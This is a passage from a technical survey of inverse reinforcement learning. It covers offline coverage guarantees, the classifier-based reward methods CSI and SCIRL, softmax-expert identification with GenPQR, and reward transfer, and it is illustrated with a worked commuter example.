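The first step uses the distance, the second uses the optimality of $\hat\pi$ under $\hat r$, and the third uses the fact that $\hat r$ is never too high. Since $r$ is feasible, $J(\pi_E;r)$ is the best possible return, so the trained agent loses at most $\epsilon$. Without the assumption that the expert is optimal, the chain would show only that the agent does nearly as well as the expert. The third step needs pessimism because the trained agent may go where the expert never went. If $\hat r$ were too high there, the agent could pursue reward that doesn't exist, as happened in the worked example.

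The data must cover the evaluation policy $\pi$. With $d_h^{\pi}$ and $d_h^{b}$ for how often the evaluation policy and the data-collecting policy produce each state and action at step $h$, the requirement is

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{b}(s,a)} \;\le\; C^*,$$

where 0/0 counts as 0. If the commuter is always at the station at the second step and the people in the data are there on one evening in ten, the ratio for her action there is at least 10. If they never go to the station, it is infinite and the guarantee disappears. For small $\epsilon$, the number of trajectories needed is about $H^4 S C^* \log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$, where $\log\mathcal N$ measures the variety of value functions under consideration and is at most of order $S$. A lower bound shows that the dependence on $C^*$ is unavoidable.

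When the data come from the expert and the expert is also the evaluation policy, $C^*=1$, and one factor of $H$ disappears if the rewards are bounded by 1. So expert data alone give a reward on which one can safely train an agent. This is consistent with the "bitter lesson", although the two seem to conflict. Each untried action has the full deduction of order $H$, so an agent trained on $\hat r$ has a strong incentive to avoid it and imitate the expert, which is why the agent is safe.

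Lazzati and colleagues object that this approach can't recover its target, the older feasible set, because the deduction for an untried action never shrinks, however many trajectories the dataset contains. The resulting rewards make the expert only nearly optimal, whereas every reward in PIRLO's subset makes the expert exactly optimal with high probability. They also object that the guarantee holds only if the data-collecting policy is sufficiently close to the expert's.

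The first objection matters less to someone who wants to train an agent in the same environment than to someone who wants to know which rewards are possible, because errors in places the expert never visits don't affect the bound on the agent's return. The second objection also applies to Lazzati and colleagues, who assume that the exploratory policy takes the expert's actions wherever the expert goes. PIRLO's extra term grows without limit as those actions become rare in the data. Zhao and colleagues can also handle experts that randomise, but if the learner sees only sampled expert actions, their general bound requires the expert to play each of its actions with a probability large enough to detect.

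## Learning a reward from a classifier of the expert's actions

PIRLO can check a candidate reward, but someone has to supply the candidate. One cheap source is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. If the inputs are states and the categories are actions, a classifier trained on demonstrations predicts what the expert does, which is behavioural cloning. Many classifiers compute a score $q(s,a)$ for every action and pick the highest:

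$$\pi_C(s) \in \arg\max_a q(s,a).$$

An optimal policy also picks the action with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) and *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) each present an algorithm based on this similarity. If the expert is optimal and the classifier predicts its actions correctly, the classifier's score $q$ and $Q^*$ are highest for the same action. One can then treat $q$ as an action-value function and work out the reward it implies. Most earlier methods instead had to repeatedly propose a reward, solve the whole reinforcement learning problem for it and compare the result with the expert.

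### Two rounds of supervised learning

The 2013 algorithm is called CSI, for cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning. The fullest account is by Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, his doctoral thesis. CSI uses the expert's state-action pairs and a second dataset of transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$, which can come from anyone. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's pairs, and keep both its score $q$ and its policy $\pi_C$.
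2. For each transition in the second dataset, compute a target $\hat r_i = q(s_i,a_i) - \gamma\, q(s_i',\pi_C(s_i'))$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $\hat r_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$. The fitted function $\hat R_C$ is the learned reward.

The second step uses the reversed Bellman equation, with one observed next state in place of the expectation. Because $\pi_C$ picks the action with the highest score, $q(s',\pi_C(s'))$ equals the equation's maximum, $\max_{a'} q(s',a')$. Where the classifier is right, this is also the score of the expert's action. Each target is correct on average over the possible next states, so the regression can average out the noise from using only one.

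With unlimited data and a perfect regression, CSI would return

$$R_C(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[q(s',\pi_C(s'))\big].$$

The score $q$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for this reward, so $\pi_C$ is optimal for $R_C$ whatever the scores are. The expert is optimal for it too if the classifier has copied the expert correctly. (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using* (2025) also combines classification with regression, for softmax experts.)

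### What a misclassified state costs

When the classifier picks the expert's action in a state, that action has the highest score and the learner gap $G_L$ is zero. The gap can be positive only in states where the classifier picks something else. The classification error

$$\varepsilon_C = \Pr_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[\pi_C(s)\neq\pi_E(s)\big]$$

is therefore an upper limit on how often $G_L$ is positive. In the two-step example, the estimate of 15 for $b$ in $s_1$ would count as a classification error, and training would push it below the 10.5 for the expert's action. That would remove the learner gap of 4.5.

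$\rho_E$ is the expert's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state, whereas the occupancy $d_E$ gives early steps more weight. If the commuter goes home and stays there forever, $\rho_E$ puts all its weight on her home, and a classifier could get the office and the station wrong without increasing $\varepsilon_C$. If she instead returns to the office every morning and repeats the cycle, each of the three places gets a third of the weight.

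Let $\Delta q$ be the largest difference between the highest and lowest score in any one state. The average learner gap under $\rho_E$ is then at most $\varepsilon_C\,\Delta q$. As in the worked example, the learner gap is how much the expert's choice loses under the learned reward. The performance difference lemma converts this into a loss of return. An expert that starts from $\rho_E$ also has occupancy $\rho_E$, so its expected loss under $R_C$ is at most $\varepsilon_C\,\Delta q/(1-\gamma)$.

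An imperfect regression adds a second term. The theorem in Klein's thesis, whose proof he credits to Bilal Piot, is

$$0 \le \mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*_{\hat R_C}(s) - V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R_C}(s)\big] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_C\,\Delta q + \varepsilon_R\,(1+C_{\hat\pi})\Big),$$

where the subscript on $V$ gives the reward used to compute the values and $\hat\pi$ is an optimal policy for the learned reward. The regression error and the concentration coefficient are

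$$\varepsilon_R = \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\big|R_C(s,\pi(s))-\hat R_C(s,\pi(s))\big|, \qquad C_{\hat\pi} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t \max_s \frac{(\rho_E^{\top} P_{\hat\pi}^t)(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

We compute the coefficient by starting from the states the expert visits, following $\hat\pi$ for $t$ steps, and comparing the probability of being in each state with the expert's probability of being there. The coefficient is close to 1 if $\hat\pi$ behaves like the expert, and infinite if $\hat\pi$ reaches a state the expert never visits.

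The coefficient multiplies only the regression error. Classification errors reduce the expert's return in states the expert visits, and $\varepsilon_C$ already measures them there. But an agent trained on $\hat R_C$ may seek reward where the regression was poor, and the coefficient has to account for this. The maximum over policies in $\varepsilon_R$ selects the action with the worst error in each state, so the regression must also be accurate for every action in the expert's states, including actions the expert never takes.

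### A perfect score and a trivial reward

This theorem does not involve the true reward and shows only that the expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward. It therefore holds for any deterministic expert, however bad. If the expert plays $b$ in $s_1$, the classifier learns to give $b$ the highest score there, and the learned reward makes $b$ the best action. One assumes that the expert is optimal only when interpreting the learned reward as the expert's goal.

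Even for an optimal expert, the bound can be zero while the reward is useless. Take a classifier that gives a score of 1 to the expert's action in each state and 0 to every other action. It makes no errors. The highest score in every next state is 1, so the reversed Bellman equation gives

$$R_C(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma & \text{for the expert's action},\\ -\gamma & \text{for any other action},\end{cases}$$

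whatever the transition probabilities are. With $\gamma=0.9$ the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. This is the trivial reward from the first section with 0.1 added throughout.

In the error identity, classification controls $G_L$ but not the value error $\delta$, because the classifier's training doesn't tie its scores to actual returns. Any further information in the learned reward comes from restrictions on the form of $q$ or $\hat R_C$, such as requiring all states to share a small number of features.

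Klein and colleagues discuss the related objection that the zero reward trivially satisfies their bound. They reply that a classifier would be very unlikely to produce it. If all scores are zero, the classifier has to guess at random, and with $A$ actions it is wrong a fraction $(A-1)/A$ of the time. This reply applies to the zero reward but not to the trivial reward, which comes from a classifier with no errors.

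### Building the reward into the score

The 2012 algorithm, SCIRL (structured classification for inverse reinforcement learning), restricts the form of the reward from the start. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R_\theta = \theta^\top\phi$. The original paper uses features of the state alone, but they can also depend on the action. The expert's feature expectation is the discounted total of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert:

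$$\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi_E\Big].$$

The reward is linear in $\theta$, so $Q^{\pi_E}_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)$. SCIRL estimates $\mu^{\pi_E}$ and trains a classifier that scores each action by $\theta^\top\hat\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)$. The weights that best predict the expert's actions are also the weights of the reward, so SCIRL needs no regression step.

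Suppose the commuter cares only about minutes on foot and minutes in a vehicle, and her table lists them as negative numbers. Ignoring the taxi, going to the station means 10 minutes on foot and $0.9\times20=18$ discounted minutes on the train. Going to the bus stop means 5 minutes on foot and $0.9\times40=36$ discounted minutes on the bus. If a minute on foot has weight $w$ and a minute in a vehicle has weight $v$, the classifier predicts her choice correctly when $10w+18v < 5w+36v$, or $w<3.6v$. An observer learns that she minds a minute of walking less than 3.6 times as much as a minute of riding. The observer can learn about this trade-off because no weighting of these two features gives the trivial reward.

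To calculate the 36, the observer had to know where the other route leads and what she would do at the bus stop. Similarly, SCIRL needs the feature expectation of every action in the demonstrated states. Estimating it takes much less computation than repeatedly solving for an optimal policy, since it only requires evaluating the expert's policy. But the data have to contain actions other than the expert's.

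The guarantee for SCIRL is

$$0 \le \mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*_{R_\theta}(s)-V^{\pi_E}_{R_\theta}(s)\big] \le \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar\varepsilon_Q + \varepsilon_C\,\frac{2\gamma\|R_\theta\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\|R_\theta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute reward. With $\varepsilon_Q = \theta^\top(\hat\mu^{\pi_E}-\mu^{\pi_E})$ for the error in the score, $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ is the difference between its largest and smallest value across actions, averaged over $\rho_E$. The coefficient is

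$$C_f = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t,\,s}\frac{(\rho_E^\top P_{\pi_1}\cdots P_{\pi_t})(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

which allows a different policy at every step and takes the worst case. As with CSI, the bound concerns the expert's return under the learned reward.

SCIRL's bound also multiplies the classification error by the coefficient, because SCIRL's score estimates $Q^{\pi_E}$, while CSI's score is an optimal value function for $R_C$. An expert can look optimal by its own values in every state it visits and still make a mistake, as the commuter did when she passed up a cheap bus because she would have walked home from the stop. Such a mistake cannot be detected from errors measured on the expert's states, so the bound needs a factor that covers the states an optimal policy would visit.

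Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, restate the bound with a smaller coefficient that covers only the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. They also assume that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. This makes the coefficient finite, but it also means that the expert eventually visits every state, which excludes the example of the commuter and her bus stop.

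### When there are only expert transitions

Both algorithms have a version that learns from the expert's trajectories alone, and neither theorem covers it.

With expert data only, CSI can compute targets only for actions the expert took. The regression has to extrapolate the rewards of all other actions, and as Klein points out, nothing prevents these estimates from being higher than the rewards of the expert's actions. An agent trained on that reward would pursue the actions with high estimates, as in the worked example. Klein addresses this by adding artificial data. In every demonstrated state, each action the expert did not take receives a target equal to the lowest $\hat r_i$ in the dataset minus 1.

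If the regression fits these targets, the expert's action has the highest immediate reward in every demonstrated state. Lazzati and colleagues derived the same condition for rewards that are certain to be feasible when only expert data exist. CSI imposes this condition directly, so it also rules out the commuter's real preferences.

SCIRL's heuristic rests on an assumption about mistakes. Klein describes a driving-school car with two sets of controls, in which a prankster in the passenger seat briefly nudges the wheel. A good driver corrects the nudge and carries on, having lost a moment. SCIRL therefore assumes that any action other than the expert's only delays the expert by one step:

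$$\hat\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a) = \gamma\,\hat\mu^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s)) \quad\text{for } a\neq\pi_E(s).$$

Klein warns that this probably fails where a single wrong action cannot be undone.

The heuristic also changes what the classifier learns. The expert's action now scores $\theta^\top\hat\mu$ and every other action scores $\gamma\,\theta^\top\hat\mu$, so the prediction is correct whenever $\theta^\top\hat\mu$ is positive. A constant positive reward achieves this in every state, although it makes all policies equally good. The classifier's penalty on large weights determines which of these rewards is chosen. If there is one feature per state, minimising SCIRL's objective gives a reward that is never negative and is zero in every state missing from the demonstrations. An agent trained on this reward tries to return to the states the expert visited. That can be a good way to imitate the expert, but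 the reward contains little information about why the expert went there.

### The driving simulator and the mountain car

Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL with this heuristic on a simulated three-lane highway. The expert was rewarded for speed, penalised for driving off the road, and penalised more heavily for collisions. The learned reward had 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position, its speed and the position of the nearest other car. They gave SCIRL between 9 and 400 expert transitions and ran the experiment 50 times for each amount. They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same data and with an older algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which repeatedly solves for optimal policies and was given the simulator's exact dynamics.

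SCIRL did better with about ten transitions than the classifier did with 400. With about a hundred, its return matched the older algorithm's and was close to the expert's, and a run took roughly a hundredth of the older algorithm's time.

Klein's thesis adds CSI and a second task, the mountain car, in which an underpowered car in a valley has to reverse up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The demonstrations started on the opposite side of the valley from the goal and never included states with the car near the goal and moving away from it, but the tests started anywhere. The learners received 10, 30, 100 or 300 expert transitions. One of them, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also needs non-expert data and received 1,000 random trajectories of five steps.

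With 30 transitions, SCIRL reached the goal faster than the classifier or the relative entropy method did with any number of transitions. CSI was clearly better than SCIRL with 10 transitions, but with more, Klein found no significant difference between them at the 1% level. Both came close to the expert. On the highway, CSI had a small but statistically significant lead over SCIRL with 49 or more transitions.

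These results come from small test problems in 2012 and 2013, and the comparison slightly favored SCIRL and CSI over the classifier. Both methods learned their rewards from expert data alone, but training an agent on those rewards required more information. In the thesis, the highway agents were computed from the known dynamics and the mountain-car agents learned from the 1,000 random trajectories, neither of which the classifier had. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, report that the training method used for the mountain car often gives poor results on learned rewards when it has only the expert's transitions.

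### Learning a reward or copying the policy

If a classifier already predicts the expert's actions, one could simply use its policy. Piot and colleagues compared the two options, beginning with a bound for the copy. For *any* reward $R$, including the true one,

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^{\pi_E}_R(s) - V^{\pi_C}_R(s)\big] \le \frac{2\|R\|_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_C.$$

By the performance difference lemma, the loss is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average gain, over the expert's states, from taking the expert's action for one step and then following the classifier's policy. That gain is zero where the expert and the classifier choose the same action, and at most $2\|R\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ elsewhere. This does not require the expert to be optimal. The general version has a concentration coefficient, which equals 1 when the data come from $\rho_E$.

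SCIRL's bound has a larger coefficient than the bound for the copy, plus an additional error term, and Piot and colleagues conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors. The two bounds also limit different quantities. The bound for the copy limits the return the copy loses under the true reward, which is what a user cares about. SCIRL's bound limits the expert's loss under the learned reward and gives no guarantee about the true return of an agent trained on that reward. The theoretical case for copying is therefore stronger than the constants alone suggest.

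The experiments were less favourable to copying. Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. For each problem, they drew 100 sets of demonstrations, with 50 to 500 steps of expert behaviour. They trained agents on the learned rewards with full knowledge of the dynamics, and measured how much of the expert's return was lost from a uniformly random starting state.

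| True reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Random value for every state and action | Classifier better as data increased |
| Non-zero for at most one state-action pair in 50 | Reward learning better |
| Random value for every state, whatever the action | Reward learning better, by more |

Their explanation is that when every state and action has its own reward, the immediate choice matters most, and a wrong action loses little reward because similar rewards are available at the next step. When rewards are rare or depend only on the state, one wrong turn can keep the agent away from them for a long time, and a classifier does not use information about where actions lead. They do not prove this. The uniform starting states also matter, because the bound for the copy holds on the expert's own states, while the test includes many states with few or no demonstrations.

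The 2014 paper tries to give a classifier some of this information without training an agent on a learned reward. Its algorithm, RCAL, applies the reversed Bellman equation to the score during training and adds a penalty proportional to the average of

$$\Big|q(s_j,a_j) - \gamma\max_a q(s_j',a)\Big|$$

over observed transitions. Of two scores that predict the expert equally well, it prefers the one that implies smaller and sparser rewards. RCAL returns the classifier's policy and uses the reward only to choose between scores. The preference for sparse rewards is an assumption about the task, like Ng and Russell's preference for large gaps.

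Piot and colleagues also changed the transition probabilities after learning, while keeping the same set of possible next states for each action. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough demonstrations, agents trained on the learned rewards did better in the changed problems than a perfect copy of the original expert, so no method that only copies the old policy could match them. With a random reward for every state and action, the old policy remained nearly optimal and the classifier was the better choice. The transition changes were milder than the commuter's train strike, in which an action stops leading where it used to.

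## Softmax experts: replacing the maximum with a log-sum

A commuter who takes the train every single evening never shows how much worse the taxi is. If she took the taxi once in a while, the frequency would be a clue. One evening in three suggests a close call, and one in a thousand suggests a strong dislike. The softmax expert makes this idea exact. It takes each action with probability

$$\pi_E(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}},$$

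where the temperature $\tau>0$ sets how noisy the choices are. At a high temperature all actions are about equally likely, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the expert settles on the best one.

The values in this formula are not quite the earlier $Q^*$. They solve the soft Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

The soft equation differs from the ordinary one only in that a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum. With $A$ actions, the log-sum-exp lies between the largest action value and that value plus $\tau\log A$, so the soft equation approaches the ordinary one as the temperature $\tau$ falls. From here on, $Q$ and $V$ without a star are soft values.

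*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) explains that economists and engineers derive this same equation from different assumptions. Economists assume that each time the agent chooses, a random shock makes each option better or worse. The agent knows the shocks but the observer doesn't (perhaps the train is unusually crowded tonight). The agent makes no mistakes, because it picks the best option given the shocks, but if they follow a Gumbel distribution, its choices look like softmax choices to the observer. Engineers assume that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for entropy, which means for keeping its choices unpredictable.

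### An equation for every action

Set $\tau=1$, which only fixes the unit of reward. Taking logarithms in the definition of the softmax expert gives $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and therefore

$$V(s)=Q(s,a)-\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$$

for every action with positive probability, which for a softmax expert means every action. Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

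Expert-action optimality gave an equation for only one action per state. Assuming a softmax expert gives one for each action, and the term $-\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ corrects for how unlikely the action is.

Suppose the commuter is a softmax expert with a temperature of 10. Dividing her table by 10 brings the temperature to 1. At the station the train is now worth −2 and the taxi −3, so she takes the train with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$ and the taxi with probability 0.27. The soft value of the station is $\log(e^{-2}+e^{-3})=-1.69$. The identity returns the same number from either action, since $-2-\log 0.73$ and $-3-\log 0.27$ are both −1.69. Working backwards to the office gives the rest:

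| Where, and what she does | Reward | $Q$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, walks to the station | −1 | −2.52 | 0.81 |
| Office, walks to the bus stop | −0.5 | −3.99 | 0.19 |
| Station, takes the train | −2 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Station, takes a taxi | −3 | −3 | 0.27 |
| Bus stop, waits for the bus | −4 | −4 | 0.88 |
| Bus stop, walks all the way | −6 | −6 | 0.12 |

The station is worth 0.31 more than the train alone. In the economists' interpretation, the extra value comes from having a choice, because on some evenings the shocks make the taxi her better option.

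With a softmax expert, unlike a deterministic one, the observer can estimate the difference in value between any two actions in a state, $Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\log\pi_E(b\mid s)$. The taxi is worse than the train by exactly 1, whereas a deterministic expert's choices would give only an upper bound on the taxi's reward.

### What the noise model costs

The log-probability of a rare action is hard to estimate. In $s_1$ of the two-step example, one action yields 10 and the other 4. At temperature 1, a softmax expert takes the worse one with probability 0.0025, or about once in 400 visits. An observer who watches 400 visits has a 37% chance of never seeing it, in which case the estimated log-probability is minus infinity. To estimate the gap of 6 with a standard error of 0.1, the observer needs to see the worse action about 100 times, which takes about 40,000 visits. The required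 number of visits grows exponentially with the gap, so the model helps least with the worst actions.

The expert's noise must also have exactly the softmax form. If someone picks the better of two actions 95% of the time, however much is at stake, an observer who assumes softmax choices will infer that the actions' values differ by $\log 19\approx 2.9$ in every state. The observer can't detect this error from the data, because any policy that gives every action positive probability is softmax-optimal for some reward, as van der Laan and colleagues note.

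Even if the softmax form is right, choices alone reveal only $r/\tau$. An observer who knows that the train's reward is −20 but assumes a temperature of 5 instead of the true 10 will estimate the taxi's reward as −25, when it is actually −30.

### Choosing one reward

The identity still contains $V$, which nobody observes. Replacing $V$ with any bounded function gives a reward that produces the same choice probabilities. This is the shaping freedom again, and Kang showed that it is the only ambiguity left for a softmax expert. Setting $V=0$ makes the reward $\log\pi_E$ itself, which requires only behavioural cloning to estimate.

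For the commuter, $\log\pi_E$ is −0.21 for the walk to the station and −1.68 for the walk to the bus stop. Her true rewards are −1 and −0.5, so $\log\pi_E$ ranks the two walks in the wrong order. But it is still much better than the trivial reward for a deterministic expert, because it gives the right difference between whole routes. Under $\log\pi_E$, walking to the station and taking the train totals −0.49, and walking to the bus stop and taking the bus totals −1.79. The true totals are −2.8 and −4.1, and both pairs differ by 1.3. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that $\log\pi_E$ gives the right difference in value between any two policies as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. It fails when the environment changes. During the train strike, sitting on the stationary train forever would give the commuter a total reward of −20, but the total under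 $\log\pi_E$ is −3.1.

To get a reward that survives such changes, the observer needs outside information. Van der Laan and colleagues require a known average reward in each state,

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s),$$

where the user supplies the weights $\mu$ and the function $g$. The simplest case puts all the weight on one anchor action $a^\dagger$ whose reward is known, like engine replacement in the bus study. Substituting the formula for the reward gives

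$$V(s)=g(s)-\log\pi_E(a^\dagger\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\mid s,a^\dagger\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the policy that always takes the anchor action, with reward $g-\log\pi_E$. It contains no maximum or log-sum, and it has exactly one solution.

Suppose the observer knows the rewards of walking to the station, taking the train and taking the bus. At the station the equation gives $V=-2+0.31=-1.69$, so the reward of the taxi is $\log 0.27-1.69=-3$.

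One can also supply $\mu$ and $g$ by assuming that the rewards in each state average zero, or by using a second dataset that records states and outcomes but no actions. For example, if doctors at one hospital record treatments and doctors with the same habits at another record how patients fared, the second dataset gives the average reward in each state under the doctors' policy, so $\mu=\pi_E$ and $g$ is that average.

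### From a classifier to a reward

The resulting method, GenPQR (for "generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward"), first trains a classifier that outputs probabilities, which gives an estimate $\hat u$ of $u=\log\pi_E$. It then solves

$$Q_{\hat u}(s,a)=\hat u(s,a)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,Q_{\hat u}(s',a')\Big]$$

approximately, by repeated regression. Each round computes the right-hand side for every observed transition with the previous round's estimate and fits a function to the results. The last estimate, $\hat Q$, gives the reward by subtraction:

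$$\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\hat Q(s,b)+g(s).$$

$\hat Q$ is an intermediate quantity here, and its average under $\mu$ estimates $-V$. It doesn't estimate the expert's action values. CSI also used a classifier followed by a regression, but it kept whatever offset the classifier's scores had in each state, whereas GenPQR computes the offset from the normalisation.

Write $\|f\|$ for the root mean square of $f$ over the states in the data and the expert's actions there. The reward-recovery theorem is

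$$\|\hat r-r\|\;\le\;\sqrt{C_\mu}\,\bigg\{\|\hat Q-Q_{\hat u}\|+\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\|\hat u-u\|\bigg\}.$$

The first term in the braces is the regression error, and the second is the classifier's error in log-probability. Given the noise model and the normalisation, every term on the right comes from something a learner can estimate. In the worked example, the bound was twice the value error, which a learner had no way to make small from demonstrations.

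The drawback is that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ returns, because the learner computes $V$ from log-probabilities, and errors in them can add up over many steps. Suppose the commuter can stay at the office for another hour, with a known reward of 0, or leave, after which we stop counting rewards. She does each half of the time. With $\gamma=0.9$, the equation for $V$ gives $-\log(0.5)/0.1=6.93$, and leaving has a reward of $6.93-0.69=6.24$. If the classifier overestimates the probability of staying by five percentage points, at 0.55, the inferred reward for leaving falls by more than 1, to 5.18.

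The coefficient $C_\mu$ is the largest ratio of $\mu(a\mid s)$ to $\pi_E(a\mid s)$. At the station, the ratio is 1.4 if the anchor is the train and 3.7 if it is the taxi. An anchor that the expert takes once in a hundred visits multiplies the bound by 10. The other coefficient, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, includes this ratio and two more. The data must cover the states where an agent following $\mu$ spends its time in the long run, and those states must cover every state that appears one step after a record in the data.

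The last condition is stricter than necessary. The commuter ends up at home for good, so in the long run an agent following $\mu$ is never at the station. But the station appears one step after the office in the data, which makes $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ infinite. The next theorem in the same paper uses a milder coefficient, which compares the records with where an agent would be after starting from them and following $\mu$ for any number of steps. If each evening contributes one record from the office, one from the next stop and one from home, this coefficient is 3. Expanding the equation for $Q_{\hat u}$ step by step shows that this coefficient can replace $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ in the bound above.

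That second theorem bounds the errors in terms of the amount of data. The classifier's contribution is of order $1/\sqrt{p\,n}$ for $n$ records, where $p$ is a lower limit on the true and estimated probabilities of every action, so the bound loosens as the rarest actions become rarer. The bounded error is also an average over the expert's choices, so an action with probability 0.0025 hardly affects it. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the actions the expert avoids, which the softmax model is meant to provide information about.

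In simulations with five actions and 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR's mean squared reward error was 0.37, against 3.40 for a reward read directly from log-probabilities. Part of this gap arose because the second figure used a different policy estimate. An older method, DeepPQR, learns the anchor's value only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. With 40 actions, such transitions were scarce, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Adding a large set of separate outcome data roughly halved GenPQR's error in a task with 20 actions. The simulated experts were all softmax agents with the temperature that the method assumes, so the experiments test estimation but not the effect of noise with another form.

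### Matching the policy needs less coverage

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires less of the data because it has a different goal. It estimates the transition probabilities from a fixed dataset, then searches for reward parameters $\theta$ that maximize the likelihood of the expert's actions. For each candidate reward, the predicted policy is the softmax-optimal one in the estimated environment, with a penalty on state-action pairs where that estimate is uncertain.

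The algorithm maximises a surrogate $\hat L(\theta)$ of the true expected log-likelihood $L(\theta)$. The two differ by at most

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_E}\big\|P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the average is over the expert's own states and actions. Errors about where other actions lead don't enter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the data need to cover only the pairs the expert visits, and they bound the number of transitions that brings the likelihood within $\epsilon$ of its maximum. GenPQR's data must also cover wherever $\mu$ leads.

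For a softmax expert, however, "the pairs the expert visits" include every action in every state that any policy can reach from the start. The sample bound requires a minimum number of records of each such pair, so under the paper's model of the expert it requires nearly full coverage. The inequality above depends less on full coverage, since pairs the expert rarely visits have little weight in the average.

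The guarantee also applies to the policy, not the reward. If the likelihood is within $\epsilon$ of the best, the learned policy is close to the expert's in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), averaged over the expert's states. Shaping changes the reward without changing the likelihood. The predicted policy is optimal for the reward plus the uncertainty penalty in an estimated environment, so a reward that reproduces the expert perfectly has to offset both the penalty and any errors in the estimate.

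The experiments used simulated robots and three kinds of transition data. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the return rose from 7,641 with data from a mediocre policy to 11,231 when the dataset also contained expert transitions, close to the expert's 12,175. Behavioural cloning reached 4,472. The same change in data made much less difference on a walking robot (3,989 against 4,201), so the results support the coverage argument unevenly.

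### Transfer and pooled data

A normalised reward is meant for use in other environments. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how errors in that reward affect a policy in a second environment with different transitions, discount factor or temperature. The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward and then treat it as known. The fitted function never solves the first environment's Bellman equation exactly, and the residual directly enters the reward and, through it, the new policy's values.

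The alternative method solves the equations of both environments together. Near the true solution, this amounts to computing how much the leftover would change the reward and subtracting that change. The leftover then has no first-order effect on the new values, though errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain. However, the first dataset must also cover the states and actions that the best policy in the second environment would produce.

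Their finite-sample bounds on the squared error of the new action values shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ in the size of each dataset. The loss in return is at most a constant times the square root of that error, so halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data from both environments. The constant grows as the new temperature falls and as the new optimal policy's least likely action becomes less likely. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for a nearly deterministic policy. The main analysis assumes that the observer knows the expert's probabilities exactly.

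In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, the joint method cut the squared value error from 5.41 to 3.17 when expert data were scarce, but it reduced the loss in return only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the method had more than three times the reward error of the two-stage procedure but gave better values in the new environment, so a smaller average reward error evidently does not guarantee a better reward for the next task.

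Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address gaps in the data by pooling data from many agents. Their opening example is a closed train line whose commuters weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. For a fixed normalisation, each agent's reward is a linear function of its log-probabilities plus a constant. They assume that each agent's log-odds relative to a reference action are a weighted sum of $k$ shared patterns, with weights specific to that agent.

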